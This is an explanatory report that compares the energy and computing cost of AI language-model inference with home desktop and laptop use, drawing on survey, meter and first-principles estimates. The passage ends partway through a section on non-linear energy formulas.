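# The energy and computing cost of AI inference compared with desktop computing

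## What is being compared, and in what units

AI inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer, as opposed to training the model. Most inference happens in data centres, on servers with many accelerators, which are chips used for the arithmetic in AI models, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Desktop computing happens on a machine beside its user, which draws a modest amount of electricity while someone is using it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question from a desktop computer uses both.

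Public figures for the energy of one AI query differ by more than a factor of ten. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft study, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) give two reasons: some measurements count only the accelerators while others include more of the machinery, and many tests run a model under conditions unlike those of a large service. The units therefore need to be settled before anyone can compare the energy and computing used by AI with that used by a personal computer, work out how AI's use scales with the model, or judge when a general model is a more efficient way to get computing done than programs written for each job. That last question treats the model as an abstraction layer, a level of a computing system that lets people state what they want without handling the details beneath it.

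### From prompt to reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is about 400 tokens. The model is a very large set of learned numbers called parameters. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some for each token, called its active parameters.

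A model produces a reply in two phases. In prefill, the accelerator reads the whole prompt at once and builds a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In decoding, it writes the reply one token at a time, and for every token it must fetch the parameters and the cache from memory again. The speed of the chip's arithmetic limits prefill. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that memory limits decoding because the chip does very little work with each parameter it loads, so its arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for more data.

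A model reads input much faster than it writes output. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a model of about 7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU. A decoding step, which writes one token, took 6.7 milliseconds. A step that read a prompt of 7,142 tokens, or more than 5,000 words, took 158 milliseconds, about as long as writing 24 tokens.

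The cache grows with the text because it holds two sets of numbers (keys and values) for each token in every layer of the model. Its size in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number uses about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 33 gigabytes, all of which the accelerator reads again at every decoding step.

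Fetching billions of parameters to write one token for one person is wasteful, so servers use batching, which means processing many requests together so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. The number of requests processed together is the batch size. Each request still needs its own cache, so batching helps less with very long conversations.

Two newer kinds of use can generate many more tokens per request. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and OpenAI counts and bills those tokens as output although they don't appear in the answer. An agent is a model run in a loop. It calls tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done, so one request from a person can trigger dozens of replies from the model.

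### Power and energy

A watt is a rate of energy use. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used in one hour at a rate of one watt, or 3,600 joules. Laboratories tend to work in joules and operators in watt-hours. The unit of comparison in the rest of this report is the desktop-hour, 67 Wh, which is the energy that an average US home desktop (51 W) and its monitor (16 W) use in an hour of active use. Both power figures come from Urban and Roth's *Energy Consumption of Consumer Electronics in U.S. Homes in 2024*.

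Confusing power with energy makes AI look far worse than it is for short replies. A server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts (the limit for NVIDIA's newer eight-GPU server, the DGX B200, is 14.3). Oviedo and colleagues assume that a busy H100 server runs at about 70% of its maximum, or 7.1 kilowatts, which is more than a hundred times the power of the desktop and monitor. Yet a typical reply of 300 tokens, or about 225 words, uses only about 0.3 Wh, because the server is writing many other replies at the same time. The whole server uses that much energy in roughly a sixth of a second. A person needs about a minute to read the reply, and in that time the desktop and monitor use 1.1 Wh, more than three times the energy used to write it.

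Longer output reverses the result. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a 5,000-token reply from a large model uses a median of 3.9 Wh, as much as the desktop uses in three and a half minutes. If most of those tokens are hidden reasoning, there may be only a few lines to read.

The same distinction explains why, in most everyday use, generating a reply (decoding) takes more energy than processing the input (prefill). Prefill draws high power but finishes quickly, while decoding draws less power but runs for many steps (*The Cost of Context*, 2026).

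### What a figure counts

The system boundary of an energy figure is the list of things it includes. The narrowest boundary includes only the accelerators. A wider one adds the rest of the server, mainly its CPUs and memory. A data-centre boundary adds idle machines kept ready for spikes in demand, as well as cooling and power conversion. The widest adds manufacturing the hardware and training the model.

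In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by each of these layers for Google's Gemini assistant. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in total, of which accelerators took 58%, host processors and memory 25%, idle machines 10% and building overhead 8%. A method closer to the usual benchmark gave 0.10 Wh, because it counted only the accelerators and only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Averaged over all sites, the accelerators used 0.14 Wh, so the narrower boundary lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.7 and the choice of sites lowers it by another factor of 1.4.

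Elsworth and colleagues leave out training, outside networks and the user's own device. Someone who uses a chatbot on a desktop uses energy for both the prompt and the desktop, but no per-prompt figure includes the desktop's electricity. AI saves energy in this case only if it shortens the person's time at the desktop or replaces heavier computing.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a standard measure of a data centre's energy overhead. ISO (2016) defines it as the energy used by the whole data centre divided by the energy used by its computing equipment over the same period. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the sites it surveyed, or 1.36 when larger sites count for more, and new large sites report 1.3 or lower. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*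 gives 1.09 for the company's fleet. A reply that uses 0.20 Wh at the server therefore uses 0.22 Wh including overhead in an average Google data centre and 0.30 Wh in an average surveyed one. PUE doesn't measure whether the computing is useful, so a data centre full of servers doing nothing useful can still have a low PUE.

Training energy is harder to assign to a single prompt. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, gives around 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That share depends on how many prompts the model will answer over its lifetime and on what counts as development. For the three companies that Ostrovsky charts (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), the final training run made up less than a quarter of research and development compute, so "including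 training" can mean either that run alone or a total more than four times as large. Manufacturing raises the same difficulty, and the desktop-hour leaves it out too. A comparison that includes making the accelerators should also include making the desktop computer.

### Mean, median and marginal energy

A few prompts use far more energy than the rest, which pulls the mean (the total divided by the number of prompts) well above the median (the prompt in the middle). Elsworth and colleagues therefore chose the median as a better guide to what a typical user does, but they calculate it in a slightly unusual way. They rank the models by average energy per prompt and use the average for the model that serves the middle prompt, so long and short prompts to the same model get the same figure.

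Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries underestimates total energy use. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query, but in their model a billion queries a day use 0.7 GWh, or 0.7 Wh each. An allowance of 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking explains part of the difference. The rest arises because the distribution is skewed, with a mean of a little over 0.5 Wh per query before that allowance.

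Marginal energy is the extra energy that one more request uses. Because of batching, it can be far below the mean. Luo and colleagues measured 2.66 joules for a decoding step of the 7-billion-parameter model with one request in the batch and 9.15 joules with 256. Each request gets one token per step, so a token takes 2.66 joules for a user who has the chip alone and an average of 0.036 joules in the full batch. Energy per step grew almost linearly with batch size, so each added request used only about 0.025 joules per token. The gap between mean and marginal energy is wider on a lightly loaded chip. With eight requests, the mean would be about 0.36 joules per token and the marginal energy still 0.025.

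A GPU reports one energy total for the whole batch, so the energy of a single request has to be estimated. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, a 2025 paper on automated energy measurement, multiplies the average energy per output token while the server is busy by the average length of a reply. This gives a sound average but a poor estimate for individual requests. Luo and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the energy of one batch of eight requests. The first divided it by tokens, with output tokens weighted five times as heavily as input tokens. The second gave each request its fair share, meaning the extra energy it causes, averaged over every order in which the eight could have joined the batch. For a request with a long prompt and a short answer, the token method gave 356 joules, while the fair share was 127 joules.

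The fair share also depends on whether to count idle power, which the chip would draw even with no work to do. *JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, subtracts it. The later paper includes it, and it makes up between 24% and 46% of the energy there. Subtracting idle power suits an estimate of the energy added by one more prompt. For a year of use, subtracting it seems wrong, because operators install servers to meet demand and those servers draw idle power.

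### Per token, per prompt, per completed task

Energy per token is the easiest unit to benchmark, but it can easily mislead. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents running on two versions of the same model, one with its parameters stored in about 8 bits each and one in about 4. On a database query about sales, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token. Both versions got the query right all ten times, but the 4-bit version needed 59% more tokens to finish. Multiplying the ratios for energy per token, tokens per completed task, and energy outside the model calls gives 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29, so the 4-bit version used about 29% more energy per task.

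Failed attempts widen the gap between the energy per model call and the energy per completed task. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, each completed task uses the energy of one successful attempt plus, on average, (1 − *p*)/*p* failed ones, which is one failure at a success rate of a half and three at a quarter. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) followed an agent that failed twice at a logic problem and succeeded on its third attempt. The agent used about 23 joules per model call, 159 joules for the successful attempt, and 487 joules for all three attempts.

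Energy per prompt worked well enough as a unit when a prompt produced one short answer. Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that agents have made it a weak unit, because one request may now trigger a chain of hidden model calls, searches and retries. The completed task is the only unit that applies to both a model and a conventional program.

### One prompt, eight figures

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The first two drafts get the facts wrong, and the third is good enough to send. On the same day, nine-tenths of the service's prompts each use as much energy as one of these drafts, and the other tenth go to a reasoning model and use 4 Wh each. The numbers in this example are invented, but the energy figures for the layers are of the same order as Google's.

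| What the figure counts | Energy | Time for a desktop and monitor to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Extra energy in the accelerators when one draft joins a busy batch | 0.05 Wh | 3 seconds |
| Accelerators, average share of the batch | 0.15 Wh | 8 seconds |
| Whole server | 0.21 Wh | 11 seconds |
| Server and idle machines | 0.24 Wh | 13 seconds |
| Data centre, at a PUE of 1.25 (also the service's median) | 0.30 Wh | 16 seconds |
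| Data centre, with a share of training and manufacture | 0.45 Wh | 24 seconds |
| Data centre, mean over all the day's prompts | 0.67 Wh | 36 seconds |
| Data centre, one completed letter | 0.90 Wh | 48 seconds |

The highest figure is eighteen times the lowest, and each is correct for some question. A tenant deciding whether to ask for one more draft needs a figure near the top of the table, while a grid planner needs the mean. A comparison between the chatbot and a letter template in a word processor should use 0.90 Wh, plus the electricity the desktop used while the tenant read three drafts.

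## What surveys and meters show about personal computers

The desktop-hour comes from a study of US homes in 2024 by Urban and Roth of Fraunhofer USA, a research organisation. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents the electronics industry, commissioned it. Urban and Roth estimated how much power each kind of device draws in each mode (active, idle, asleep or off) and how many hours a year it spends in that mode, then multiplied the two and added up the results. They didn't meter a sample of home computers.

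### The 2024 survey

The hours come mainly from an online survey of 2,043 households in November 2024. Urban and Roth asked people how long they had used each device the day before, because people remember yesterday better than a typical week. They also asked respondents to recall being the first person to use the desktop that day and to describe the state they found it in. They didn't ask directly whether people turn their computers off at night, because many might give the answer that sounds responsible.

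The power figures come from earlier field studies, measurements by Fraunhofer and the association's member companies, and public product databases, including one from ENERGY STAR, the US efficiency label. Sampling error is only 2–3% for common devices, so most of the uncertainty comes from the watts and hours assigned to each mode.

For the average desktop computer, without its monitor, the calculation runs as follows.

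| Mode | Power | Hours a year | Energy a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 51 W | 1,445 | 73.7 kWh |
| Idle | 34 W | 4,645 | 157.9 kWh |
| Asleep | 2.2 W | 1,195 | 2.6 kWh |
| Off | 0.8 W | 1,475 | 1.2 kWh |
| Total | | 8,760 | 235 kWh |

The average desktop is in use for about four hours a day and idle for nearly thirteen more. Idling accounts for 67% of its electricity use.

Portable computers use far less energy than desktops. They draw 14 W when active and 5.4 W when idle, and use 42 kWh a year, a little over half of it while idle. A monitor draws 16 W and uses 55 kWh a year.

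### Three ways to count an hour

The desktop-hour includes all the power the desktop and monitor draw during active use. This is the right figure for a computer that someone turns on for a task and turns off afterwards.

Many desktops stay on when no one is using them. For those, an hour of active use adds only 17 Wh, because active power is 17 W higher than idle power. Whether AI saves electricity by saving time therefore depends partly on whether the computer is turned off afterward. A typical 0.3 Wh chatbot reply has to save about 16 seconds of work to offset its own energy if the desktop and monitor are turned off as soon as the work is done, and about a minute if they stay on.

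A third method assigns all of the year's idle energy to the hours when someone was using the machine. The desktop then uses 163 Wh per active hour, and with one average monitor the total is about 200 Wh, three times the desktop-hour. That figure is useful to a household working out how much electricity its desktop uses, but it would be misleading for a single task, because finishing one task sooner doesn't stop the computer idling overnight.

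An hour of desktop use is also a high baseline for comparison, since US homes have more portable computers in use than desktops. A laptop uses 14 Wh per hour, or 30 Wh with an external monitor. During the minute a person spends reading a typical chatbot reply, the laptop alone uses 0.23 Wh, slightly less than the energy used to generate the reply.

### Why the figures fell after 2020

Urban and Roth estimate that US homes used 38% less electricity for desktops in 2024 than in 2020, 43% less for notebooks and 52% less for monitors.

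The fall in monitor energy use is the easiest to explain. *Display Energy Use in Homes* (Urban, 2022) put the average monitor at 25 W and 86 kWh a year in 2020. By 2024 each monitor used about 36% less energy, and homes had about 24% fewer of them. The average screen had grown from 21 to 24 inches, but people had retired many older, less efficient displays. The 16 W figure is somewhat uncertain because power use depends on brightness. In tests of 43 recent monitors, raising the brightness from a standard setting to the maximum added a median of 12 W. If people kept their monitors halfway between the two, the average would be about 5 W higher and the desktop-hour about 72 Wh.

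For computers, less use isn't the main explanation. Reported active use fell by about 40% from 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. But the estimated time that computers spent switched on, active or idle, rose by nearly 10%, apparently because fewer were going to sleep. About 62% of desktops went to sleep, hibernated or turned off when people stopped using them in 2020, compared with only 33% in 2024.

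The fall therefore depends on computers drawing less power, and the evidence for that is the weakest. ENERGY STAR tests measure a computer while it idles with no user programs open. Urban and Roth scaled those results by "real-world adjustment factors" to estimate what computers draw in homes, both idle and active. They warn that the factors are based on tests from nearly a decade ago and may not fit current machines. *How Our Post-Pandemic Tech Habits Are Quietly Reshaping Home Energy Use* (Peck, 2026), written by a director of the association that commissioned the study, credits the overall fall in home electronics energy use largely to more efficient products and doesn't mention this caveat. Computers probably have become more efficient, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the article suggests.

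### Where adjustment factors come from

Urban and Roth don't name the tests behind their factors, but Dayem, May-Ostendorp and Mercier (2016) show how such factors work in *Determining a Real-World Adjustment Factor for Computer Energy Use*. They tested eight computers for utilities that were proposing a California efficiency standard. They first ran the ENERGY STAR test, then repeated the idle measurements with browser tabs, documents and antivirus software open. They also measured power during tasks such as streaming, video calls and games.

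With realistic use, annual energy use was 14.5% above the ENERGY STAR estimate for desktops, 25% above it for desktops with built-in screens and 41% above it for notebooks. Power during active tasks was 53% above the level in the idle test for desktops and nearly 120% above it for notebooks. The increase was larger for notebooks because their chips cut power more when lightly loaded.

Desktop chips have since changed in the same way, which makes old factors less reliable. If a new desktop draws much less power than an old one when idle but about as much when busy, multiplying its idle power by the old machine's factor gives too low a figure for active power. The 51 W in the desktop-hour may therefore be an underestimate, and the 17 W gap between active and idle use may be too low by a larger proportion.

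However, 67 Wh may be too high for an hour of light use such as writing letters. Dayem and colleagues treated email and word processing as idling, because they add so little to a computer's power, while the people in the 2024 survey presumably counted both as using the computer. An hour of writing letters may therefore use closer to 50 Wh (34 W for the desktop plus 16 W for the monitor). On the home computers in the California tests, a video call added an average of 9 W and a game added 26 W.

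### What meters recorded

Meters on real computers provide a check, but the best available readings are old. *Computer usage and national energy consumption* (Desroches, Fuchs and colleagues, 2014) used data from plug meters on 64 home computers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2012. The meters took a reading every two minutes for an average of more than five weeks.

The 45 desktops in the sample drew an average of 66 W when on. The meters couldn't separate active use from idling, so the comparable figure for 2024 is the average over both modes, 38 W. If both figures are right, the average power draw of a desktop when on fell by about two-fifths in twelve years.

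The figures for hours of use are harder to reconcile. The metered desktops were on for an average of 7.3 hours a day, compared with nearly 17 in the 2024 estimate. Another metering study from about the same time, in the Pacific Northwest, found 11 hours. Computers may well stay on longer now that fewer of them go to sleep, but Urban and Roth say it is unclear how reliable the increase is. If the 2024 desktop were on for only 7.3 hours a day, with the same four hours of active use, it would use about 125 kWh a year instead of 235. The desktop-hour would stay the same, because it depends only on watts.

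Other evidence also suggests that idling wastes a lot of electricity. Desroches and colleagues cite a study of Minnesota homes that used meters and occupancy sensors in 2008 and 2009. It found that almost three-quarters of the desktops' electricity was used when nobody was in front of them. Desroches and colleagues' own data suggest a smaller share. In eight of the ten computer-monitor pairs they had readings for, the monitor was on for at least 60% of the time that the computer was. A lit monitor is only a rough sign that someone is there, but these readings suggest that people were present for more of the time than in the Minnesota study.

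Averages also hide large differences between homes. The metered desktops used a mean of 194 kWh a year but a median of 125 kWh. The desktop that used the most electricity was on 88% of the time and used 563 kWh.

### The European figures

The European Commission's *Computers*, a page on its efficiency rules, gives 100 kWh a year for a desktop in 2020 and 29 kWh for a notebook. The desktop figure is less than half the American one, mainly because the European figures leave out energy used in active modes, which the Commission considered too uncertain to regulate.

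Excluding active use from the American figures as well leaves about 162 kWh for a desktop and 24 kWh for a notebook. This removes more than half of the desktop gap and puts American notebooks slightly below European ones. The rest of the desktop gap comes from idling. Desktops are idle for 45% of the year in the European estimate, compared with 53% in the American one, and the European figure of 100 kWh implies that they draw no more than about 25 W when idle.

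The European Commission roughly estimates that including active use could raise its figures by 150%. A desktop would then use 250 kWh a year, close to the American total, but the match is probably a coincidence. To use the extra 150 kWh at 51 W, a desktop would have to be in active use for about eight hours a day, twice what Americans reported. However, the European figures include office computers, which people may use for longer.

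Better tests could settle some of this. The European Commission is considering one that would measure active power directly while a computer runs short simulated tasks, such as editing text, sorting a spreadsheet and playing a video. The Consumer Technology Association's *Desktop and Notebook Computers* (2026), the US version of an international test standard, has updated assumptions about how long home and office computers spend in each mode. Those would improve estimates of the time spent in each mode, but not of the power drawn.

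### Gaming PCs

A powerful gaming PC uses about nine and a half times as much electricity during play as an average desktop. In *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*, Bade measured a whole PC built around Nvidia's top consumer graphics card of 2025. It drew 631 W in one game, 636 W in another and 725 W in a stress test, not counting the monitor.

The same PC drew 118 W when idle, more than twice what an average desktop draws when active. If it idled for as long as the average desktop does, it would use 548 kWh a year on idling alone, not counting any gaming. With an RTX 3090, a card from two generations earlier, it still drew 100 W when idle.

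The ratings printed on components are a poor guide to how much power a computer uses. *Taming the Energy Use of Gaming Computers* reports that complete gaming systems peaked at about half their rated power, but it still estimates that a typical gaming PC of its time, with its display, used about 1,400 kWh a year. That is six times as much as the average US desktop used in 2024.

*A Plug-Loads Game Changer*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of 26 gaming systems, including consoles, found that annual energy use ranged from 5 to more than 1,200 kWh. The choice of game and the hours of play affected energy use more than the choice of technology did. The average for desktops is therefore a fair guide to the energy used for office work and web browsing, but a poor one for games, 3D rendering or running an AI model on a home graphics card.

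### What a meter at the plug misses

A meter at the plug doesn't measure the energy used to make the computer. The European Commission says that, on average, extracting materials and manufacturing account for more than half of a computer's life-cycle energy. If that figure is right, including them would more than double the energy attributed to each hour of use. The share must vary with use, and would be smaller for a desktop that idles all night for years than for a laptop replaced after light use. Keeping a computer longer spreads the manufacturing energy over more hours.

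The desktop-hour figure also leaves out the home network. Urban and Roth estimate that an internet gateway, the box that connects a home to its provider, draws 15 W around the clock and uses 128 kWh a year, three times as much as a portable computer. Assigning all of that energy to one person at a desktop would add 22% to the desktop-hour, but phones, televisions and other computers share the gateway, and it draws about the same power when nobody is online. An extra hour of browsing therefore probably adds close to zero to the gateway's energy use.

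The 67 Wh excludes the energy that data centres use for web searches, email, video and online documents. Urban and Roth think that this remote energy and the energy of manufacture together may be about as large as the electricity that home electronics use directly, but they don't give a separate figure for computers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question might otherwise have run several searches and opened a dozen web pages, so a comparison that counts the chatbot's servers but not the servers behind those searches and pages would understate the energy used by the conventional method.

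## What calculation from first principles predicts

Anyone who knows a model's size, the length of a reply and the hardware can estimate the energy the reply uses without a meter. The calculation counts the arithmetic the model does and the data the chip moves to do it. Outsiders rely on this method for closed models such as OpenAI's, because they cannot measure the servers.

### Operations per token

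To produce a token, a model multiplies a number by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the full count as 2N plus a term for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the text before it. Training needs about 6N operations per token because it also computes how to adjust every parameter.

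*SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule from the parts of a standard model. If d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), a layer has 4d² parameters in its attention step and 8d² in the feed-forward network that follows. Using each of these 12d² parameters once takes 24d² operations. Attention adds another 4d operations for each token already in the context.

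Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The 2N rule gives 140 billion operations per token. Attention adds 2.6 million operations for each token of context. That comes to less than 2% of the total at 1,000 tokens of context, but equals the 2N figure at about 53,000. The formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) implies that in a model eight times the size, attention reaches the same share of the work at twice the context.

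The model has to process every input token, so doubling the length of a prompt doubles the 2N part of the computation and quadruples the attention part.

### The energy of arithmetic and of memory

The simplest energy estimate divides the number of operations by the operations per joule that the hardware achieves. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and is rated at 700 W, so it does at most 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Inference falls far short of that, mainly because the chip spends much of its time reading memory. Each decoding step reads the parameters once for the whole batch, plus each request's key-value cache.

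Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use published measurements of the H100 that put arithmetic at 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and memory traffic at 11.68 picojoules per bit. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit parameter takes about 187 picojoules, and using it for one token takes about 1. Putting the two parts together gives:

energy per output token ≈ 0.52 pJ × operations + 93 pJ × (parameter bytes ÷ batch size + cache bytes)

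The formula gives these figures, in joules per output token, for the 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit parameters and a cache of 0.33 megabytes per token of context.

| Batch size | Context (tokens) | Arithmetic | Reading parameters | Reading the cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 13.1 | 0.03 | 13.2 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
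| 64 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 0.21 | 1.64 | 3.06 | 4.9 |

Processing 64 requests together instead of one at a time cuts the energy per token by a factor of more than 40, but increasing the batch from 64 to 256 only halves it again. With a long context, the cache accounts for most of the energy.

These estimates are lower bounds because they leave out idle power and everything outside the accelerator. For the 7-billion-parameter model that Luo and colleagues measured, the formula gives 1.3 joules for a decoding step with one request. They measured 2.66 joules, including idle power.

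### When memory sets the speed

A chip can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time for one decoding step of a dense model with a short context as the larger of two terms:

- reading the parameters: p × N ÷ B
- doing the arithmetic: 2 × N × b ÷ C

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can read per second, b the batch size and C the operations the chip can do per second. The two terms are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × B). N cancels out, so this critical batch size depends on the chip and the precision of the parameters but not on the size of the model. *How fast can an LLM go?*, a post on an engineer's blog, gives a figure of 295 tokens per step for hardware equivalent to two H100s.

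Each decoding step processes one token per request in the batch, usually fewer than 295 in total. Prefill processes the whole prompt in one step, so a prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) gives a lower threshold of about 100 input tokens.

*Inference Arithmetic*, by the same blogger, gives an example of a 69-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter and serving 64 users. Each step reads 69.3 GB of parameters and 16.1 GB of caches, which takes 12.75 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take only about 2.2 milliseconds, so even a perfectly run server would use at most 18% of its arithmetic capacity. With only one user, the server would take 10.4 milliseconds per token and use about 0.3% of that capacity. Serving the other 63 users therefore makes each step less than 25% longer.

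### What this means for larger models

For a dense model with a short context, the memory and arithmetic terms are both proportional to the number of parameters, N. Doubling N therefore doubles the energy per token at a fixed batch size, whether memory or arithmetic is the limit. Storing parameters in fewer bits or serving more users with each read helps when memory is the limit, and more efficient arithmetic helps when arithmetic is.

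In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but different requests in a batch use different parameters, and the chip has to read all of those. If each token uses one expert in s, Erdil expects a batch of b requests to use a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the experts. With s = 16, one request uses 6% of them, 16 requests use 64%, and 64 requests use 98%. A busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step. The batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading memory also rises, roughly by the ratio of total to active parameters, so a model with a quarter of its parameters active would need about 1,200 requests instead of 295. Such a model saves the most energy on a service with enough users to fill batches that large.

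A model's speed is a poor indicator of its energy use. Erdil finds that time per token grows only as roughly the square root of a dense model's size, because operators spread larger models over more chips. At their fastest settings, Llama 3 8B generates 966 tokens per second for each user on 11 GPUs, and Llama 3 70B generates 234 on 26. The 70B model is about four times slower but, at the same batch size, uses nearly ten times as much GPU time per token, slightly more than the ratio of the parameter counts.

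### Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for GPT-4o

The best-known calculation of this kind is Epoch AI's, for GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading general-purpose model in early 2025.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion in total, a quarter of them active | 100 billion |
| Operations per token | 2 per active parameter | 200 billion |
| Operations per reply | 500 output tokens | 10¹⁴ |
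| Time at an H100's peak | 989 trillion operations per second | 0.1 seconds |
| Time in practice | 10% utilisation | 1 second |
| Power | 70% of 1,500 W per chip, including server and data centre | 1,050 W |
| Energy | 1,050 W for 1 second | about 0.3 Wh |

The hardware achieves about 95 billion operations per joule in this estimate, some fifteen times fewer than the H100's peak.

Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for model size and reply length. Its best guess for GPT-4o's total size was 200 billion parameters, and replies in a large set of chatbot conversations averaged under 270 tokens. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

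The 10% utilisation figure matters most and is the hardest to check. Epoch AI inferred it partly from prices. Renting enough H100s to generate a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents if the chips ran at their 8-bit peak, but providers charged an average of $3.50. If providers made no profit, utilisation was about 6% of the 8-bit peak, or 13% of the 16-bit peak used in the table. If they made a profit, utilisation was higher and energy use was lower. The 10% figure is also well below the 18% ceiling in the 64-user example.

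The 70% for power comes from tests by Microsoft researchers, who found that GPUs doing inference typically drew 60–80% of their rated power. A chip using a tenth of its arithmetic capacity may draw this much because its memory system runs at full capacity during decoding, which roughly offsets the power saved by the idle arithmetic units. This explanation comes from *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of smaller devices.

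### Why the older estimate was 3 Wh

Before this, journalists and researchers widely cited a figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, often adding that this was ten times the energy of a Google search. Google had published the figure for a search in 2009. Alex de Vries calculated the 3 Wh figure in 2023, starting from an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI attributes most of the gap to the assumed response length. The older estimate assumed 2,000 output tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is four times as many as Epoch's. It also assumed 175 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, and servers running at full power instead of 70%. Together, these three differences make the older estimate about 10 times higher (4 × 1.75 × 1.43).

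They match the whole gap partly by luck, because the estimates also differ in other ways. De Vries assumed an older, less efficient chip, the A100, and 4,000 input tokens per query, which both raise the figure. But the 800 W per chip covered only the server, while Epoch's 1,500 W includes the data centre.

A measurement from the same period supports the higher figure less than it seemed to. Luccioni and colleagues found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used about 4 Wh per query. But Epoch AI points out that this research system handled 558 requests an hour without batching, so the energy used to read the parameters was not shared between requests.

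### Long inputs

The 0.3 Wh figure is for a short typed question. For an input of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, Epoch AI's estimate rises to about 2.5 Wh. For 100,000 tokens, or some 200 pages, it reaches almost 40 Wh, as much as the desktop and monitor use in 36 minutes.

Ten times the input thus takes about sixteen times the energy. If the energy for reading has one part proportional to length and another proportional to its square, both figures fit a linear part of about 0.19 Wh per thousand tokens and a squared part of 0.2 Wh at 10,000 tokens and 21 Wh at 100,000. The magazine article therefore takes a lot of energy mostly because it has so many tokens, while attention accounts for about half the energy for the 200 pages. On this split, reading a token takes about a third of the energy of writing one, which is plausible because prefill uses the chip's arithmetic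 units much more fully.

The server doesn't repeat this computation for each later message about the same document, as long as it keeps the cache. The quadratic term is also the weakest part of the estimate. Google already accepted inputs of one to two million tokens, and Epoch AI thought Google had almost certainly found a way to avoid quadratic growth. It was unknown whether OpenAI had done the same.

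### The same operations on a desktop

An ordinary processor would need a minute or two for the 10¹⁴ operations in Epoch's reply. Its peak speed is the number of cores times the clock speed times the operations per cycle. A desktop processor with 8 cores running at 4 GHz, each doing 32 operations per cycle, reaches about a trillion operations per second, so the reply would take about 100 seconds at that speed.

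Graphics chips are much faster. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* lists a peak of 20.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second for Nvidia's RTX 3070 for laptops, now an old chip. At that rate, it would need about 5 seconds. Today's high-end desktop cards are faster.

Memory is the main obstacle at home. With 100 billion active parameters at two bytes each, the chip has to read 200 GB for every token. The RTX 3070 can read 256 GB per second, so 500 tokens would take about six and a half minutes, and its arithmetic units would be almost entirely idle during that time. The card would also have to store all 400 billion parameters, or 800 GB, far more than any home graphics card can hold. People who run models on their own computers therefore choose much smaller ones.

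### Where the 2026 models depart from a straight line

Many estimates treat energy as a fixed amount per output token. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues tested that assumption on 13 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, running up to 1,024 requests at a time on an H100, with inputs and outputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens. Their own formula follows from the operation and memory counts:

energy = a × output + b × input² + c × input × output + d × input + e × output² + f

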